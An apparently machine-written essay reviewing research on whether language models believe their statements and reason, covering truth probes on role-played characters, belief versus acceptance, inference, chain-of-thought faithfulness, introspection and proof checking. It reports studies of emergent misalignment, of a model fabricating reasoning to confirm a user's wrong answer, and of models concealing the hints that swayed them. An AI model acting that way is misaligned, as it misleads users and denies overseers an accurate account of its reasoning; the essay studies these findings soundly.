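Role-play changes a model's statements without adding thousands of documents that support them. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will output the claim that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists later concluded does not exist. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 such characters, ten of them historical people and five typical figures of their period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected.

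They trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements that Marks and Tegmark had collected, and scaled the scores so that the false statements averaged 0 and the true ones averaged 1. To test the model's behaviour, they made it appear to have asserted a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

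The researchers induced the characters in several ways. A prompt describing the character made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as that person every time, but hardly changed the probe's readings of what was true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character changed the readings only slightly more. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself as that character.

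For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in probe score for falsehoods | Falsehoods defended | Reasoned from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
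| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed a similar pattern. Its probe scores rose by 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15, and it defended 17.3, 41.6 and 43 per cent of the falsehoods.

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For emergent misalignment, the rise in probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behavioural results seem to cover all 13 categories of statement the researchers tested. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe the 0.124 for Open Character Training both as a rise in score and as a gap between falsehoods the character would have believed and those the character would have rejected. The contrast between the first row and the other two is still large. After training on 300 answers, Llama identified itself as the character 98.4 per cent of the time,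 but it usually dropped the character's false claims when someone questioned them, often while staying in character.

Standing by a claim is an imperfect sign of belief, because it also depends on how readily a model gives in. The misaligned Llama defended only 35 per cent of the ordinary truths it had asserted, a smaller share than of its harmful falsehoods, but we would not conclude that it disbelieved the rest. Comparisons within one model are more useful. The Llama trained on 300 answers defended 64.9 per cent of the truths a character would have known, 14.2 per cent of the falsehoods the character would have believed, and 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods the character would have rejected. The character's beliefs therefore had some effect on which claims the model defended, but whether a claim was true had a much greater effect.

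Probe scores also predicted which falsehoods a model would defend. It defended about 7 per cent of the falsehoods that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the scores left most of the variation unexplained.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, suggest how a network might keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. Three models with about 7 billion weights could answer correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup's real colour. In these models, one group of activations held the colour, and separate groups determined whether the model answered about Anna's belief or about reality.

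When the researchers replaced the part that held the colour with the same part from a text about another colour, the answer changed to the new colour, both for questions about reality and for questions about Anna. The part that stores "blue" therefore doesn't mark whether the cup is blue or somebody only thinks it is. This is another reason why an intervention that changes an answer isn't enough to identify a model's belief, since the researchers might have changed a belief that the model attributes to Anna.

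### Truth, consensus, plausibility and coherence

Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth. But they have evidence that the probes don't track what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and this probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

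Other results suggest that the probe measures more than truth. In Llama, falsehoods the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after training on 300 answers, where 0 is the average for simple false statements. If training raised these scores by only 0.05, they were about 0.38 beforehand. The high scores might reflect plausibility, since clever people once believed these claims. But falsehoods the characters would have rejected on the same topics scored almost as high, so the probe may be less reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

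To tell whether a probe measures a model's degrees of belief or merely the consensus among people, researchers need statements nobody has an opinion about. Levinstein and Herrmann propose describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws a ball at random. A probe that measures degrees of belief should give "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4.

A more elaborate comparison could test all the alternatives together. Take a passage about an invented town where Alvarez and Brandt stood for mayor. It contains four details:

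1. The official count gives one candidate 1,105 votes and the other 1,096.
2. Before the count, nearly all the residents were sure that a particular candidate had won.
3. One candidate's party has won every election there for thirty years.
4. The passage ends with a speech by a supporter who talks as if a particular candidate had won.

The statement "Brandt won" comes immediately after the speech. The count determines whether the statement is true, the residents' opinion supplies a consensus, the party's record makes one result more plausible, and the speech determines whether the statement fits the text before it. Each of these four details can favour either candidate, so the passage has 2⁴ = 16 versions.

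Researchers would train the probe on ordinary facts and apply it unchanged to these passages. For each detail, they would subtract the probe's average score on the eight versions where the detail favours Alvarez from its average on the eight where the detail favours Brandt. If the probe tracks truth, only the count should make much difference to its score. If it tracks consensus, the residents' opinion should affect the score, and if it tracks coherence, the speech should.

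The passage has to include the vote count because opinions and past results are also evidence of who won. Without the count, a sensible reader would rely on them, so a probe that responded to them might be detecting a reasonable belief. Once the reader knows the official result, opinions and past results add nothing. Researchers would also have to check that the model can say which candidate got more votes, since a probe can't find a belief the model can't form.

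A probe that passed might still be detecting only what follows from the passage. Tests on real facts are harder to design because researchers usually rely on experts to label them, so the statements labeled true are also the ones experts believe. Arithmetic is an exception. Probably nobody has written down 4,817 × 36 = 173,412, so a probe that separates many such equations from close but false ones can't be relying on anyone's opinion of them.

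### Belief and acceptance

Even a probe that passed all these tests might not have detected a belief. Friedman and Duede compare belief with acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman described in 1992. A person who accepts something treats it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not they believe it. For example, a barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent. She reasons from this consistently and it guides what she does in court, but she may not believe it and might not rely on it elsewhere.

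An acceptance could pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, since it can be accurate, fairly coherent and useful across many subjects. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by how each responds when circumstances change. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while an acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. They argue that probes are far too coarse to detect this difference, so researchers must observe a model's behaviour in many settings.

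They support this with an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers studying their brains applied signals across the whole fish and learned how it avoids interference from other fish. They did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish catch some. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

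This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but behaviour alone can also mislead. Anyone who judged the role-playing Llama by its first answers would have concluded that it believed in the aether. Herrmann and Levinstein's test for use already requires some behavioural evidence, and researchers could extend it by recording probe scores and decisions together in different circumstances. In the election example, they could ask the model to name the winner in a quiz, a legal notice and a comic sketch, then tell it that a recount has reversed the result. A belief should change after the recount but not between the quiz and the sketch, even if the model prints a different answer in the sketch.

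Some philosophers think human beliefs are fragmented, so a person can sincerely believe one thing in one context and something incompatible in another. If they are right, variation between contexts doesn't prove that a state is only an acceptance. The variation still makes a model harder to predict, because knowing what it relies on in one setting doesn't establish what it will rely on in another.

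The falsehoods Slocum and colleagues implanted differ in this respect. Llama's false view about baking temperatures affected the code it wrote as well as its direct answers. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text, which looks more like acceptance than belief.

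## Whether machines reach conclusions because of the reasons for them

A belief can be true, well supported and firmly held, and still be held for the wrong reason. Ingrid had excellent evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but a black cat convinced her instead. A language model might similarly contain accurate information about an election and answer "Alvarez" only because the user seemed to want that answer. A truth probe can't detect the difference, because it measures what a model represents at one moment, not how the model came to represent it. Lewis asked what good grounds for a belief have to do with whether the belief actually occurs. In a neural network, researchers can investigate this by changing the grounds and checking whether the conclusion changes too.

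### Taking premises to support a conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example of reasoning. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

Some thoughts cause others without any reasoning. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but the man hasn't inferred one from the other. Boghossian explains the difference with his Taking Condition, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The gloomy man doesn't meet this condition, since he doesn't take his enjoyment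 to support anything. Smithies quotes and rejects the condition in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*.

The condition could lead to an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts "P" and "if P then Q", but won't accept Q until Achilles adds the premise that if both of these are true, Q is true. The tortoise then asks for another premise, that if all three are true, Q is true, and so on.

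Boghossian thinks the regress can start in two places. If I have to infer that my premises support my conclusion, that inference needs its own act of taking, which needs another inference. He replies that in basic cases I don't infer the support, because it simply strikes me as obvious. But I still have to use this impression, and Smithies sets out what using it seems to involve:

1. P supports Q.
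2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

This is itself an inference, so it seems to need a further act of taking. Boghossian answers that when a tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left, the intention guides his stroke without his having to reason about it. Smithies objects that the player hits a backhand because he combines this intention with a belief that the ball is coming to his left, and that combining them is a quick, unconscious inference. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious processes inside a person can't satisfy the Taking Condition, but concludes that philosophers should drop the condition.

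The regress is less of a problem for machines. In the string machine, modus ponens is built into how the machine works rather than stored as another string, so when the strings match, it copies W without needing another premise. Carroll's dialogue suggests that every reasoner, human or not, must at some point move from premises to a conclusion without consulting a further statement, as the machine does. But the machine doesn't take its premises to support W, so if the Taking Condition is right, it avoids the regress only because it isn't reasoning.

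Boghossian himself excludes machines because he is interested in inference as something a person does and can be held responsible for. We don't hold a computer responsible for reasoning badly, though we might blame its designers, builders or users. He excludes the visual system for the same reason, and doubts that other animals qualify.

Smithies thinks this excludes too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who has arrived, although nobody would blame her for a mistake and she has no concept of one thing supporting another. *Who is a Reasoner?* adds an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied this method if the adult's hands had been free, but not if they had been occupied. They seem to have reasoned that someone with free hands would have used them unless the head was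 necessary. Boghossian can reply that he chose a sense of "inference" that suits questions about responsibility. He allows that what we call inference in animals and machines may be a transition that depends on content. His exclusion of machines therefore follows from the sense he chose, whatever we discover about how they work.

Horst, in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth*, sets a requirement that is harder for machines to meet. He holds that reasoning aims at truth, and that having an aim takes more than a reliable disposition to form true beliefs from true ones. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't aim to dissolve. He concludes that reasoning exercises a special power that can fully explain its own exercises. The comparison with sugar leaves out learning, however. Training keeps some of a network's dispositions because they led to right answers, and on a teleosemantic view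 this gives them a standard that they can fail to meet. Sugar has no such standard, though having one may be less than Horst means by having an aim.

### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, offer an account of inference that doesn't start from conscious thought. They define a bare inferential transition as a move from one representation to another that meets three conditions:

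1. Both representations have parts, arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence.
2. The system's architecture includes a logical rule, such as modus ponens, and the move fits the rule because of how those parts are arranged.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the move.

A rule belongs to the architecture if the system conforms to it whenever nothing interferes. The system doesn't need to store a statement of the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts.

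Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. Suppose someone learns that bananas are red, and that all the yellow ones she has seen were part of a prank. If she used to infer that a fruit was yellow from the fact that it was a banana, she will stop. But if she merely associated bananas with yellow, only repeated experience of one without the other will break the link.

They also cite evidence that logical form affects people's thinking even when they haven't consciously seen all the premises. In 2012 Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. An association between p and q should have helped in both directions. The result suggests that the difference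 between modus ponens and affirming the consequent can influence what happens in a brain. Van Dyk's critics doubted that a logical relation could cause anything, but the relation doesn't have to act on neurons if the brain has a process whose steps match it.

On this account, a built-in rule is enough for implicit taking, and explicit taking adds a disposition to endorse the step. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes a view between these two, in which a reasoner appreciates that a conclusion follows through a feeling. Having this feeling is a way of monitoring her own thinking without forming a belief about it.

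Neural networks may look unsuited to following logical rules. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out that a basic network learns many separate responses. It might learn to label one range of images "train" and another "cherry", but learning the right response to trains gives it little help with cherries. He calls such computation content-specific. Modus ponens is not content-specific, because it works the same way whether the premises are about rain or elections.

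Every network runs on a computer whose circuits perform the same operations on all numbers. Shea's distinction concerns the patterns of activation that represent trains and cherries, not the circuits, and depends on whether the network treats those patterns according to a common principle.

### Variables and syllogisms

Suppose a short program contains the lines a = 7, c = 3, b = a, d = c and e = b. To find e, you trace it back to b, then to a, then to 7, and ignore c and d. In 2025 Wu and colleagues trained a network on problems of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that it first relied on shallow patterns tied to particular contents, and later developed a general procedure for following such chains. Specialised components moved information between positions in the text according to the program's structure, whatever the variables and numbers were. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by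 changing the network's activations and observing the effects.

This directly answers Lewis's question in one small case. The line b = a is part of the ground for concluding that e is 7. If someone changes it to b = c, the procedure leads to 3 instead. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the procedure counts as a bare inferential transition, because the network's vectors may not have the sentence-like parts that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, and because the procedure might fail in unusual conditions where a built-in logical rule would still hold. They don't doubt that the procedure is general or that the network uses it.

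Wu and colleagues' network learned only these programs. Results for models that learned from ordinary text are more mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that such models can form a circuit (a group of components that work together) that handles syllogisms on any subject, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. For example, the premises that all mammals can walk and that whales are mammals imply that whales can walk. A model asked only whether this conclusion follows may still say that it doesn't, because whales can't walk.

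Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, like people, judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with common knowledge about the world. The models were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

It is sensible for knowledge to influence reasoning in some cases. Anyone who knows that whales can't walk should reject the premise that all mammals can, instead of concluding that whales can. This influence is a mistake only when the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The circuit that Kim and colleagues found shows that logical form can affect a language model's answers, but the answers don't reliably depend on form when only form should matter.

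### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A model's chain of thought may not give the reasons that produced its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it does. In a study by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unfaithful explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. The model had combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People usually explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation separately from the procedure it used.

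The same study compared two examples of written reasoning. When the model had to multiply 5 by the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the root was 0.8 and the answer was 4, and the researchers found components that carried out these steps in order. They then asked for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and confirmed the user's answer. This time, the researchers found from its components that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would fit. The cosine is about 0.755 (taking the angle in radians), so the right answer is 3. Only the first explanation describes the model's reasons for its answer, although both look equally reasonable.

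Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model, by adding something to the prompt that could sway its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into prompts for models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

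In some experiments, the steps a network writes out don't have to make sense for it to do well. Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained some networks to find paths through mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search method, and trained others on steps taken from unrelated mazes. The second group did about as well, and in some cases better. This may be because writing more tokens gives a network more computation to work with, whatever the tokens mean. Millière and Buckner cite this research as a reason not to treat a chain of thought as evidence of reasoning.

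That can't explain every success, because on problems too long for a single pass the model has to use intermediate results it has written down. When DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" to count the letter D, its answer probably depended on the letters it had written. Researchers can test this by changing one letter in the text. If the count changes, the written step was at least one cause of the answer. Researchers have to test each kind of problem separately, because the maze experiments show that a network can write steps it doesn't use.

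### Whether models can observe their own reasons

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. A model that could introspect, that is, detect and report its own internal states, might do better.

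Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a state that represents another of the model's states. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a model that judges whether a film review is favourable also relies on its internal states, but its verdict is about the review rather than about those states.

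Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two conflicting claims was stronger inside them. For example, a model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France and then read evidence that the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, using only the numbers that the network assigns to words such as "France" and "Rome" before any processing. Llama 3 70B predicted the strength of the learned fact correctly 46 per cent of the time, and the classifier did so 50 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have got its result from the words themselves, without observing any conflict.

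A different experiment does require privileged access. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered the activations of Claude models by adding a pattern that represented a concept, and found that the models could sometimes detect the change. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, four other models often reported that someone had altered their activations, even when told to distinguish the two cases. This shows that Lindsey's result has another possible explanation, but it doesn't refute the result, because the researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model he used.

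A 2025 experiment described by Singh and colleagues gives more encouraging evidence. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different features. The models then reported these weights accurately, and the researchers had strong safeguards against the models guessing them from the input. The models may have learned facts about themselves in training instead of observing their decisions. Even so, they correctly identified the considerations that governed their choices, which the stocking shoppers failed to do.

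A model that can't introspect might still be able to reason. On Boghossian's account, someone who infers from last night's rain that the streets are wet has to appreciate that the conclusion follows. That is a fact about rain and streets, and she can appreciate it without knowing what her neurons are doing. The experiments on introspection are mainly a reason to distrust models' explanations of how they reached an answer.

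### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is the hardest case for someone who denies that machines ever reach conclusions because of the reasons for them. A model can't produce a long, original proof by agreeing with the user, and it can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A new theorem has no answer key, but a program called a proof checker can test a proof of it.

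Lean is a programming language in which people, or models, can write mathematical statements and proofs. Checking a proof involves three steps:

1. An author writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. The author writes a proof, which Lean expands until every step is explicit.
3. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed list of rules, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

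If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the kernel has no faults and the author has not added extra axioms. This doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks. Like the string machine, the kernel works entirely on the form of symbols, and its results are useful because its rules are sound.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the author claims in English. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there. An author who forgets this may prove something other than what she intended. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Anything is true of every even prime number greater than two, because there are no such numbers. So someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, which is difficult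 when the definitions are new.

The kernel's acceptance of a proof is also little evidence of how the model found it. A program that typed at random and kept only what Lean accepted would keep only genuine proofs. This method would even pass Pritchard's test, since it would not have led to a false belief about a neighbouring theorem, but its reliability would come entirely from the checker.

The random typist would also find almost nothing. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, with 20 plausible moves at each step. That gives 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. A theorem may have many proofs, but not nearly enough for a random search to succeed. A model that chose a suitable move 95 per cent of the time would complete all 100 steps in about one attempt in 170, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, and the checker would pick out the successful attempt. In this example, the checker explains why the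 accepted proofs are correct, but we need the model's choices to explain why any were found.

So the tracking belongs mostly to the model and checker together. If a step had been invalid, the model might still have written it, but the checker would have rejected it. The model alone depends less on the mathematics, and we can measure this dependence by how often its proofs fail when checked. Training that rewards proofs a checker accepts can strengthen the dependence, and the model keeps what it learned when it later works without the checker. Keller and Eisenmann mention AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to write formal proofs.

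A sceptic can still say that nothing in this arrangement takes premises to support a conclusion. The model chooses the steps of a proof but can't guarantee that they are valid, and the kernel only applies rules to check them, whereas a mathematician both chooses steps and checks them. But she also makes mistakes and relies on colleagues to find them, so dividing the work of producing and checking a proof doesn't by itself show that nobody has reasoned. It is harder to say whether the model understands what it proves.

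### What understanding would require

A mathematician can check every line of a proof and still complain that she doesn't understand why the theorem is true. On one account, she doesn't grasp how the parts depend on one another. Someone who understands a proof can say which step would fail without a certain assumption, and whether a weaker result would survive. Researchers could test a model for this by removing one assumption from a theorem it has proved and asking it either to repair the proof or to find a counterexample. Lean could check both kinds of answer. A model that did this reliably for new theorems would have much of what we look for in a student, though it might do well in algebra and badly in geometry.

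Another account identifies understanding with having a usable model of the world. Millière and Buckner describe a minimal version, in which a system's internal states share the structure of its surroundings and guide what it does. A more demanding version also requires the system to be able to use these states to work out what would happen in situations it hasn't met.

An example in Keller and Eisenmann's survey shows the difference between having information and being able to use it. A woman finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. If she can't see inside, she will expect chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that she would know what was in it. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the story stated what such a change implied, for example that people can see through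 a transparent bag. The models could draw the conclusion once the missing premise was stated. These models are several years old, but a newer one could show the same pattern on less familiar subjects, even if it can prove theorems.

Keller and Eisenmann reject both the argument that language models can't understand anything because their training objective is simple and the idea that models understand in the same way as people. Both accounts of understanding fit this position. On either account, a system can understand one subject and not another, and testing is how we find out which.

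The third account requires conscious experience. Someone who agrees with Searle or Horgan would say that a person who understands a proof consciously experiences seeing that it works, and that a machine without experience understands nothing, even if it proves every theorem correctly. No test of the machine's proofs could count against this view. However, the experience is a poor guide to whether a conclusion follows. Beginners in logic often feel just as sure when they affirm the consequent as when they use modus ponens. If they later learn to tell the two apart, it is because their feeling of certainty has come to depend on the form of the argument.

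Shea proposes that the feeling that a conclusion follows is a way of monitoring one's own thinking. If so, the feeling has a function, such as making a reasoner stop and check when a step seems wrong, and a machine might have a state with the same function. Researchers could look for a state in a language model that responds to invalid steps while the model writes a proof. If suppressing that state made the model carry on past errors it would otherwise have corrected, the state would play part of the role that Boghossian assigns to taking, whether or not it felt like anything.
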